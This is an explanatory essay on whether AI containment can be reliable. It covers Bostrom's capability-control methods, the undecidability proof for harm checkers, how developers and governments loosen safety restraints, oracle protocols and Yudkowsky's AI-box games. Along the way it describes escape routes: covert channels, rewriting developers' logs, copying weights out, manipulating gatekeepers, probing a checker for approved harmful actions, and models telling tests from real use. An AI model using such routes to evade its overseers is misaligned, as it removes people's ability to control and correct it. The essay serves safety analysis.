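# Whether AI containment can be reliable, and whether developers will keep their safety restraints in place

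## What AI containment is and who can remove it

AI containment means keeping an AI system's effects on the world within limits that its developers set, whatever the system would otherwise do. For example, a developer might run a new system on computers with no internet connection, or let it write code but not send email. Containment can fail in either of two ways. A system that is very good at finding ways around barriers may find one around these limits, or the people who control the limits may remove them once keeping them means losing money, time or a lead over a competitor.

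A model is the computer program at the core of an AI system. It takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. Most models learn to do this from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An agent is a model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, points out that agents make containment more pressing because they can do harm before anyone has time to step in. In 2026, several OpenAI agents got onto the internet and took part in cyberattacks.

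A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), California's law on these companies, SB 53, covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it counts a frontier developer as "large" once its annual revenue passes $500 million.

### Containment, boxing and alignment

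The other main route to safety is alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers intend. EA Forum's *Capability control method*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, contrasts restricting what an AI can do with restricting what it wants to do. An aligned system with access to a bank's computers would leave the money alone, while a contained system would have no access, so its developers would not need to know what it would do there.

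Developers can use both containment and alignment, and some researchers see containment as a step towards alignment. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) agree with critics that containment is not a long-term solution, but they want to use it for testing. Developers are unlikely to get alignment right at the first attempt, so they will have to study systems they cannot yet trust, and a capable system might tamper with the study. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) therefore give containment two goals, which are to stop the system from changing its surroundings without permission and to keep the developers' observations of it accurate. Unplugging the network cable helps prevent escape but does not stop the system from rewriting the log files its developers read.

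Boxing is the strictest form of containment. It isolates an AI system physically or from networks, leaving few channels to the outside. The 2017 guidelines, however, treat boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing. A safety restraint is any limit that someone places on an AI system for safety, including containment, a filter that blocks questions about nerve gas, a rule about who may use a model, or a delay before its release. The wider term matters when asking whether developers will keep their restraints in place, because a company can drop a filter or skip a delay without the AI having done anything.

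The technical problem of containment is older than the worry about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* traces it to 1973, when the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to run an arbitrary program so that it could pass information only to whoever had called it. Lampson distinguished legitimate channels that designers provide, such as a text terminal, from covert channels that no designer planned. Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out the options for containing a far more capable program, and later writers have largely kept its vocabulary.

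### Bostrom's four kinds of capability control

Bostrom calls limiting what an AI can do "capability control" and divides it into boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) contrasts these methods with "motivation selection", which is roughly alignment.

Boxing reduces an AI's contact with the world. A program can make a processor give off radio signals, so a developer could put the machine in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks them. The AI needs some contact to be useful, but the developer could restrict what passes through that channel, in the extreme case to typed answers of "yes" or "no".

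Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it gains more by cooperating than by defecting. In Bostrom's example, developers build an AI whose final goal is to collect secret strings of numbers, which they generate beforehand and hand over one at a time. The next string is always worth 99% of the value the AI can still gain. A long-range plot could therefore gain it very little, and it would lose nearly everything if caught. A summary of Bostrom's chapter for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, calls the label "incentive" confusing because the method seems to overlap with shaping the AI's motives. That seems right, because the scheme works only if the developers have already managed to give the AI this unusual goal.

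Stunting weakens the AI itself, for instance by running it on slow hardware or letting it see only facts about peptide chemistry. Too much stunting leaves just another dull piece of software, while too little may let the AI overcome the handicap. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, adds that a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information.

Tripwires shut the AI down when they detect a warning sign. A detector might end the experiment as soon as the AI attempts radio contact. Other tripwires would respond to a sudden jump in some ability, or to a change in how the AI represents its goals internally.

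Babcock and colleagues' 2016 paper grades these methods as light, medium or heavy according to how much they burden the developer. An off-switch within easy reach is light, while letting an AI answer only a handful of multiple-choice questions is heavy, since it would rule out most of the reasons for building the AI. The methods that come closest to a theoretical guarantee tend to be heavy.

### What "reliable" could mean

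People who disagree about whether containment can be reliable sometimes use different standards. The strictest is that containment never fails. Alfonseca and colleagues use a standard of this kind. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. They prove that no program can make that judgement correctly for every possible machine, and conclude that we can hope at best for a very small error rate above zero.

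That points to a looser standard, a failure rate below some stated level, which is how engineers judge most dangerous technology. But somebody has to state the level and specify whether it means failures per run, per year or per model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some companies had begun to write down how much risk they would accept, and that no established mechanism existed for checking those decisions before a release.

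Containment could also count as reliable if parts of it fail but the developers always catch the failure in time. Babcock and colleagues design a container with several layers and detectors in the outer ones, so that developers would notice an AI breaking through an inner layer and shut it down before it got further. This approach depends on people or programs reacting faster than the harm spreads, and on the harm being reversible. If an AI copied its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to public websites, detecting it afterwards would help little, because nobody can recall weights once they are in circulation.

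The standard based on a failure rate needs some arithmetic, because a small chance of failure adds up over many trials. Let p be the probability that the AI escapes in a single run. It then stays inside with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that it stays inside in all of n runs is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − p)^n

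If the probability p of an escape in a single run is 0.001, the chance of at least one escape is about 10% over 100 runs, about 63% over 1,000 runs, and above 99.99% over 10,000 runs. To keep that chance below 1%, a developer would need p to be about one in 100,000 for 1,000 runs, and about one in 100 million for a million runs. Companies run popular models many millions of times, so even a very low escape rate per run can make at least one escape nearly certain over a whole deployment.

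The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the runs are independent. Copies of one model have the same weights and usually sit behind the same software, so a trick that works for one copy will probably work for the others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has found a flaw that lets it out one time in ten, and that otherwise it cannot get out at all. Averaged over both cases, p is still 0.001, and the expected number of escapes in 1,000 runs is still one. But the chance of at least one escape drops from 63% to about 1%, and if the model has found the flaw, about 100 copies get out. Testing would expose such a flaw quickly if the model also used it in tests. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers can't count on that.

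Runs can also affect each other. If one copy can leave a note for the next, the thousandth copy can start from what the previous 999 learned, and p rises over successive runs. Babcock and colleagues therefore require that simultaneous experiments have no way to communicate, and that developers can restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. Three barriers that each fail one time in ten will together let through one attempt in a thousand, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons, so Babcock and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of mechanisms. They also looked at major sandboxing products, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer, and found that every one had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years.

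### Who can loosen a restraint

These calculations don't cover cases where a person opens the container. Engineers, executives, board members, customers and governments can all loosen a restraint, by different means and often for ordinary reasons.

Engineers can remove containment without anyone having decided that they should. The 2017 guidelines warn of a container that is usable only up to a point, after which a researcher breaks something critical to security to get around a limitation. This would probably happen because the container doesn't work with researchers' tools or is frustrating to configure. Developers who have cut a machine off from the network may also connect it by accident while fixing a technical problem. Bostrom adds that a team whose project keeps halting at a tripwire may grow impatient and come to see the tripwire as the problem.

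Executives decide how much staff time goes to safety work and when to release a model, and competitors' release dates influence both decisions. Bostrom separates the problem of controlling an AI from the problem a project's sponsors have in controlling the engineers they hire, which is familiar to any employer.

Many frontier developers have tried to tie these decisions to rules written in advance. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The rules usually take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company adds certain safeguards before release. Companies began to publish these frameworks in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, records that sixteen companies agreed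 at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, that four more joined later, and that twelve had published theirs.

The company that writes a framework can usually rewrite it. The developer Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Some of the changes are small. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal and set the interval at six months in the new version, reasoning that a short deadline leads to rushed and worse tests. An outsider could read that change as sensible maintenance or as the company loosening a rule meant to bind it, and could not tell which from the policy's text alone.

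Boards can approve or refuse exceptions. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company may go ahead with a model partly because it adds little to the danger that other models already pose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that such a decision needs approval from the board of directors and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

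Customers can get looser restraints by asking for them. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for tiered access, in which it would adjust its standard safeguards after assessing how trustworthy a partner is and how beneficial the partner's project would be. Safety testers, for example, may need a model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Users of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, do not need to ask, and they can remove the safeguards more easily.

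Governments can require developers to keep safety restraints or pressure them to remove them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and maintain a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. A legislature can also repeal such a requirement, and a government agency that buys AI can make fewer limits a condition of the contract.

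## The proof that no program can check every AI for harm

Even if nobody loosens a restraint, a developer who wants a contained AI to be useful has to allow some of its actions and block others. The ideal tool would be a program that always made this choice correctly. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no such program can exist, and their proof uses a much older result about the simpler question of whether a program will ever stop running.

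### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero will stop, but a program that starts at one and keeps adding one until the total turns negative will run forever on an ideal computer with unlimited memory. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and input, whether the program will stop.

Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it runs forever, because a program still going after a year might stop the next day. It can also be hard to tell from the code, even when the code is short. For example, a program of a few lines can search the positive whole numbers for a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that a^n + b^n = c^n, and stop if it finds them. Showing that it runs forever means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

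In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in every case, which means determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program called Halt always returns either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to predict what that program would do with its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if Halt returns "stops", and stops if Halt returns "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt is wrong about at least one program.

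Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no program can answer it correctly in every case. Some cases can still be easy, as the countdown shows.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D), the container, calls Harm, then disables R if the result is TRUE and lets it run if the result is FALSE. The proof assumes a precise definition of harm, an assumption that favors containment.

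They then construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I and does the following:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and then finishes.

T has no contact with the outside world, so running it cannot hurt anyone. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if T stops and HarmHumans() runs. This makes HaltHarm dangerous when T is the countdown and harmless when T is the search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, but a checker could not establish that the second version is harmless without in effect proving the theorem.

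If Harm gave the right answer for every program, anyone could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether T stops on I, they would give HaltHarm(T, I) to Harm without running it. TRUE would mean that T stops, and FALSE would mean that it runs forever. Turing proved that no program can answer this question in every case, so no program can do what Harm is meant to do. Building Control some other way doesn't help, because whether it let HaltHarm run would reveal the same answer.

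Alfonseca and colleagues write that a harm checker would have to simulate R in isolation. The proof doesn't depend on this claim, because it covers every method of checking, including reading the code without running it.

So far the result concerns programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, they add Assumption 2. The AI's program R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Its input D, the state of the world, must be able to include anything that such a machine could take as input. The language of R must also contain at least one operation that harms humans in a finite time. From this they conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

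Assumption 2 matters because it turns a statement about all programs into a statement about one machine. If an AI will run any program it comes across and then act on the result, checking that one AI against every possible input is as hard as checking every program. But the ability to run any program isn't quite enough. A machine that runs whatever code it receives but can only print "done" is harmless, even though it can simulate a universal Turing machine and its programming language may well contain harmful operations. The corollary needs the stronger condition that whether the AI does harm can depend on the result of an arbitrary computation. A superintelligence with internet access might well meet this condition, but its designers could try to prevent that.

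### Rice's theorem and Fox's objection

Harm is one of many properties that no program can check for in every case. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial question about what programs do is undecidable, where non-trivial means that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no program can tell in every case whether two programs stop on exactly the same inputs, or whether a password checker accepts only one password. Alfonseca and colleagues think that "displays superintelligence" is also such a property, so they conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived.

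*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) extended their approach to any trait people might want in a machine, such as being moral or contained, and found a mistake in it. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits, which depend solely on what output a program gives for each input, and not syntactic traits, which also depend on how the program produces that output. For instance, some machines have exactly five internal states and others don't, but a program can easily check this by counting.

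Fox suspects that containment is syntactic, meaning that it depends on how a program runs and not only on its outputs. One program might write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then give an ordinary answer, while another gives the same answers without ever writing down the secret. Someone watching the computer's memory could learn the secret only from the first program, so only the second is contained, even though their outputs match. Intelligence may be syntactic too, since people would probably consider a chatbot less intelligent if it took a year over each reply. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem can't settle whether containment is decidable, and that the question remains open.

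This criticism seems right about Rice's theorem, but it weakens the main proof less, because HaltHarm doesn't rely on that theorem. The same argument also seems to work on Fox's own definition of containment. If a routine that reveals a secret replaces HarmHumans(), and the simulation of T never displays that secret, a perfect leak checker would also solve the halting problem. Fox, too, expects containment to be undecidable.

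### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who co-wrote the containment guidelines, has added several other impossibility arguments. His *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives a short proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do. A person who could do so could make the same decisions as the superintelligence and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Yampolskiy gives the practical example of Deep Blue, a chess computer whose developers could predict that it would try to win, but not which moves it would play.

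The proof is loose, because a person could predict a program's decisions by running a copy of it on another computer, without becoming any cleverer. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such arguments, marks this one as not rigorous and adds that it leaves room for imperfect predictions that are good enough. Containment also may not require full prediction. The programmers of a chess engine don't know its next move, but they know it will be legal, because the software generates only legal moves. A developer who contains an AI similarly wants to know that its actions will stay within certain limits.

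Yampolskiy's argument from unverifiability is harder to dispute. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) argues that any check depends on a checker that might itself be faulty, so the checker needs checking too, and so on. More checking makes an error less likely but never rules it out, and the chain usually ends with a human being, whom nobody knows how to verify. All this is true, but it is equally true of bridges and arithmetic, and it gives no reason to think that the remaining doubt is large. The bug counts that Yampolskiy cites, from 2.3 to about fifty errors per thousand lines of ordinary software, are more worrying.

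Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* applies a sharper version of this argument to an AI that designs its own successors. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. In Haider's example, an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good. It has to design a stronger AI, Deep Thought 2.0, whose actions it cannot fully predict, and it runs into a contradiction when it tries to prove that Deep Thought 2.0 is reliable. A developer who has verified one version therefore can't count on that version to prove the next one safe. But the developer could forbid the AI to build a successor, or check the successor separately.

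Yampolskiy also argues that some AI decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and simple enough for people to follow. Brcic and Yampolskiy list this claim as unproven, but they sketch a proof of a related one, that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the entire computation that produced it. Anything shorter leaves something out, and several shorter explanations will fit the same decision. An AI that explains itself could therefore choose whichever explanation is most likely to win approval. This is a practical problem for any container in which a person reads the AI's reasons before letting it act.

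Yampolskiy's boldest claim is that humanity cannot stay safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. The proof uses orders such as "disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that this rules out only explicit control, in which the AI takes each order literally. They add that the same argument would show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates other kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control the car stops in the middle of the motorway, whereas under what Yampolskiy calls aligned control it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. The paradox does not settle whether people could control a superintelligence in that way.

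Yampolskiy accepts that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully verifiable and safe, and focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. For that case, the paper concludes that people can hope for "safer AI" but never for AI that is 100% safe, and that anything less than 100% is inadequate when human survival is at stake. The claim that anything less is inadequate is a judgement about acceptable risk, and no theorem supports it. Similar arguments continue to appear. In 2026, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* combined Turing's result with Kurt Gödel's work on unprovable statements to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably.

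### Checking one AI instead of all of them

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that developers only need to check the program they are about to run, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have even proved that an operating system does what its designers specified.

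One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples supports CSER here. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols possible for its number of internal states before stopping. No program can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that the problem isn't therefore unsolvable for a given size, but that the method has to become more and more complex as the machines grow. When they wrote, mathematicians knew the answer for up to four states, and about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. This is only limited encouragement for anyone who wants to check a particular AI, because a five-state machine has just ten rules and the problem dates from 1962.

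The theorem also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that nobody can prove that opening an app won't lead to nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but accept that they cannot answer that question with computability theory.

CSER also rejects Assumption 2. Its researchers argue that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that even a very capable AI wouldn't need to run them, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary. They compare such an AI to a person with pencil and paper, who could in principle carry out any program but has reasons for choosing what to work out.

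This part of the reply is weaker against the AI systems that companies now build. Agents routinely write and run their own code, including programs that no human has reviewed. Developers also train their models instead of writing them line by line, which makes a particular model much harder to check than a particular ordinary program. Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that people would have roughly no chance of controlling a superintelligence that arrived from outer space, and that they are fortunate to be designing it themselves. Fox worries that if models stay as hard to interpret as they are, they may as well have come from outer space. CSER grants that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

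### AI systems that always stop

HaltHarm is a problem for a checker only because T might run forever. If every program in some class always stops, a checker can run each one in isolation and look at the result. Melo, Máximo and colleagues therefore propose, in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), that developers build only AI systems that are certain to stop. They present this as part of a wider programme to build AI from components with proven safety properties.

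Many neural networks already meet the condition. A typical network adds and multiplies numbers through a fixed number of layers, so each pass takes a fixed amount of work. A chatbot makes one pass for every fragment of text it produces. In principle it could go on forever, but the surrounding software stops it after a set number of fragments.

If the input to such a system is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs. A checker could try them all and apply a "judge" function that approves or rejects each output. This makes the question decidable, but the answer may take far too long to compute. A 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10^301 possible values, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

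Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method: run the judge on each output as it appears and replace anything it rejects with a harmless stock reply. This works for any model that always stops, however complicated it is inside. It guarantees that every output has the judge's approval, so the safety of the whole system depends on the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty. This is especially hard when the output is a program that someone intends to run, because the judge then has to decide whether an arbitrary program would do harm, which Alfonseca and colleagues proved undecidable.

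Undecidability can also come back when developers turn a model into an agent. An agent calls its model again and again, and even if every call ends, the agent as a whole may not. Melo and colleagues would put a limit on the total number of steps. They also suggest giving the AI a goal of the form

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that rises with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The step limit looks like the firmer guarantee. The rising cost will make an AI stop only if the AI really does pursue the goal that its developers wrote down, and developers use containment partly because they can't be sure of that.

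A computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^M steps without new input, it must be repeating itself and will never stop. A sceptic might therefore object that the halting problem is irrelevant to real computers, which all have finite memory. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a computer this way takes a much larger computer, which would itself take a still larger one to check. A single megabit of memory already allows 2^1,000,000 states. Melo and colleagues also stress that an AI that always stops can in principle be checked, but is not necessarily aligned.

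### Refusing whatever the checker cannot clear

Alfonseca and colleagues' container has to let a program run if it is harmless and stop it if it is not. The proof depends on both requirements. A container that blocks everything will never let a harmful action through, so it needs no test for harm. Its developers would still have to worry about covert channels such as radio signals, but those are a problem for physics and engineering. Alfonseca and colleagues mention one such container, a Faraday cage, but object that sealing an AI inside it would mean giving up the AI's enormous potential benefits.

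One option between total isolation and a perfect checker is a checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe. It might, for instance, refuse any program containing a loop with no fixed limit. It would then block HaltHarm when T is the Fermat search, even though that program is harmless. Undecidability allows this kind of checker because it rules out only one that stops every harmful program and no harmless ones.

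Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would leave an AI too limited to be worth having. Formal verification, which proves that software behaves as specified, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence would use general-purpose programming languages and powerful sensors, and would take the state of the world as input. They think this is unavoidable if people want help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

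They don't prove this claim about what is useful. Chatbots with a hard limit on response length always stop, and people find them useful. An AI that could only propose vaccine designs in a fixed format, for laboratories to test, would be some help in an epidemic. But the reply is stronger for agents that work for days on open-ended tasks. The more freedom an agent needs to do its job, the more of its useful actions a cautious checker will refuse, and the more its developers will want to replace the checker with a laxer one.

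Developers who can't accept so many refusals will have to use checkers that sometimes let harm through. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that some errors will remain, and Haider recommends managing the risk instead of seeking complete control. However, a low error rate across programs in general may not apply to a contained AI, which is not a program picked at random. Melo and colleagues illustrate undecidability with an AI model that contains a copy of its own checker, runs the copy on itself, and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A capable AI that knew how its checker worked could similarly search for harmful actions that the checker would approve. Developers can hide the checker from the AI and watch for repeated attempts to get past it. How often the AI would still succeed depends on its abilities and the quality of the developers' security, and can't be calculated from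 computability theory.

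## The argument that a contained AI would get out through its keepers

A simpler argument against containment relies on an AI's effect on people rather than on the proof about harm-checking programs. An AI system is useful only if somebody sees what it produces and acts on it. A useful AI therefore always affects at least one person and, through that person, whatever the person can reach. If the AI is far more capable than its keepers, the argument goes, that is enough for it to get out.

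### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security researchers studied part of this problem long before any AI needed confining. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The confinement problem is how to prevent the program from leaking that data to its owner. The customer will usually see no sign of a leak, whereas a program that does its job badly at least leaves bad results as evidence.

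Forbidding a confined program from calling any other program would be sufficient, but Lampson thought this "quite impractical", since the ban would have to cover even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can leak information. The alternative is to list every channel by which information might leave and block each one, but there is probably no rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Some channels also have to stay open. For instance, the program's owner needs to receive a bill, which contains some information about the job. Restricting the bill's format could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take much more effort. Lampson suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit how much information hidden channels carry, which is easier than closing them.

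Lampson's definition makes an exception for the caller, who is supposed to receive the output. This exception is harmless when the customer's only worry is secrecy. But a very capable AI might mislead the person who receives its output, so even a container that met Lampson's definition perfectly would not address the main worry.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a much stricter container. Developers would create an AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing inside affect the outside. They would watch how the AI behaved and then decide whether to give it access to the real world. Chalmers concluded that a leakproof version is impossible, or at least pointless, because anyone who observes the simulation lets out information that affects them, and nobody gains anything from a simulation that is never observed.

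Developers would also have to keep information out of the simulation. An AI that knew enough about human beings could predict how its observers would react, even if it never communicated with them. Chalmers therefore wanted developers to keep human writing away from it and to remove any hint that somebody had designed its world. Companies now do almost the opposite when they train chatbots on enormous quantities of human text. Following Chalmers's advice would mean giving up most of what makes these models useful.

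Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave such a world almost certainly would. He was more hopeful about weaker systems, which developers might be able to study for a while before giving them any control. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) had a similarly modest aim, to delay the harm while letting people benefit.

### Acting on advice that nobody understands

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Their book treats loss of control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could easily stop an AI from affecting the world, for example by burying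 its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but they call such an AI "safe, but useless".

Suppose the developers instead let the AI talk to one person, Alice, in the hope of getting new technology. If the technology is beyond anything people could invent, Alice will have to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand, which in effect lets the AI act through her. Yudkowsky and Soares's main point is that Alice can be immune to manipulation and still build something harmful, because she can't tell what it does. They compare checking a superintelligence's invention to checking a machine built by aliens who have a strong reason to trick the inspector. They also think a sufficiently smart AI could probably manipulate even a very suspicious gatekeeper, but they complain that readers mistake this for their main point. They expect companies not to bother with boxes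 anyway, since an AI with access to the internet and people's email makes more money.

Thinking faster than its keepers would add to the AI's advantage in understanding. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being the prisoner of captors who thought a million times more slowly. For every second the captors spent considering a message, the prisoner would have about eleven and a half days to think.

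The doubtful step in this argument is the inference that people cannot check something because they could not have invented it. Checking is often much easier than inventing. A short program can verify a mathematical proof that no human could have found, and a clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. But a trial measures only the effects its designers thought to look for, in the time they allowed. So the argument is weak where a complete test exists, but strong for complicated machines and large pieces of software, which usually have no complete test.

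The argument also depends on how large the gap between people and AI is. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* concedes that containment would be a poor strategy if AI were as far beyond people as nuclear weapons are beyond medieval knights, but considers a gap that large far from guaranteed. A Lawfare critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity among the questions the book leaves unsettled.

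### Oracles and narrow answers

Developers could try to avoid Alice's problem, which is that she builds things she doesn't understand, by asking the AI for less. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in 2012 that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes oracles as "strictly safer" than general AIs, presumably because a general AI could do anything an oracle could do and more. But people might still fall into a trap set in an oracle's answer, or come to depend on the oracle even if it never deceived them. A ministry that has relied on an oracle for ten years, and has lost the staff who could manage without it, can't in practice reject its advice, even though it has the formal right to.

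Yampolskiy's protocol narrows the answers much further by allowing only "safe questions", which a person could have answered without the AI. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for a cancer, only one of which works, and each would take three years to test. A scientist who picks at random will test the wrong one first half the time, for an average delay of a year and a half. An honest AI that says which to test first removes this delay. A dishonest AI can cause a delay of three years at most, and the scientist still finds the cure. The answer is a single bit, so it has almost no room for a hidden message. A panel of experts would review each question beforehand to confirm it was safe.

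The protocol must limit the number of questions as well as the answer to each one. A series of n yes-or-no answers can form 2^n messages, so twenty answers allow more than a million. The more serious drawback is that the scientist must already have found the two candidate cures. Most people who want a superintelligence to work on cancer want it to propose a treatment that nobody has thought of, and the protocol rules out that question. Yampolskiy offers the protocol only as a way to give researchers a little more time.

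Bostrom has suggested a way to allow longer answers. Developers would build several oracles with slightly different code and information, and people would see an answer only if all the oracles agreed. The rule suits questions with one right answer, but if five honest oracles each designed a vaccine, they would probably produce five different designs, and the rule would withhold all of them.

Each of these schemes gives up some usefulness to lower the risk, but how much it gives up for a given reduction in risk varies a great deal. Shielding an oracle's computer so that it cannot send radio signals doesn't make the oracle less useful. Disconnecting it from the internet deprives users of up-to-date information, which matters for news and hardly at all for mathematics. Replacing paragraphs with "yes" or "no" deprives them of explanations and new ideas. A developer can get a good deal of safety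 for little loss by first closing the channels that users need least. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection applies to the last remaining channel, which carries whatever the developers built the AI to produce. The cancer example suggests that safety comes in degrees, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as all or nothing when they write that letting an AI affect the world means losing "the safety". However, the safest options would be of little use to anyone hoping for major breakthroughs.

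### The AI-box role-plays

None of this requires the AI to persuade anyone to release it, but many people find it hardest to believe that it could. In 2002 Yudkowsky set out to change their minds by playing the part of the AI. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to stay in a private text chat for at least two hours and could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July. He wrote down the full rules afterwards and reports that he followed his side of them in both games. The AI player could not offer anything of real value, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI was released did not count. Both players promised never to reveal anything except the result.

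Yudkowsky won both games. By his own later account, he then played three more after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

Five games give very little evidence of how often this would happen. Even if Yudkowsky had drawn his opponents at random, three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. In fact, his policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, while his later opponents seemed to him merely curious. He won both games against the first group, which were for small sums, and one of three against the second, which were for large sums. The difference could come from the money, the people or chance. Another player, Justin Corwin, did not win every time either. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* notes that Corwin played 26 games with no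 time limit against people he had approached himself, whereas all five of Yudkowsky's opponents had approached Yudkowsky.

The secrecy makes matters worse. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have resisted. Secrecy is a reasonable way to unsettle an overconfident person, but it stops everyone else from learning why the gatekeepers gave in, or whether they took the game seriously. It also leaves readers dependent on the players' memories. On the book's website, Yudkowsky recalls a game in which only the other player staked money, and paid him $20 after losing, but under the arrangement described in 2002, it was Yudkowsky who stood to pay.

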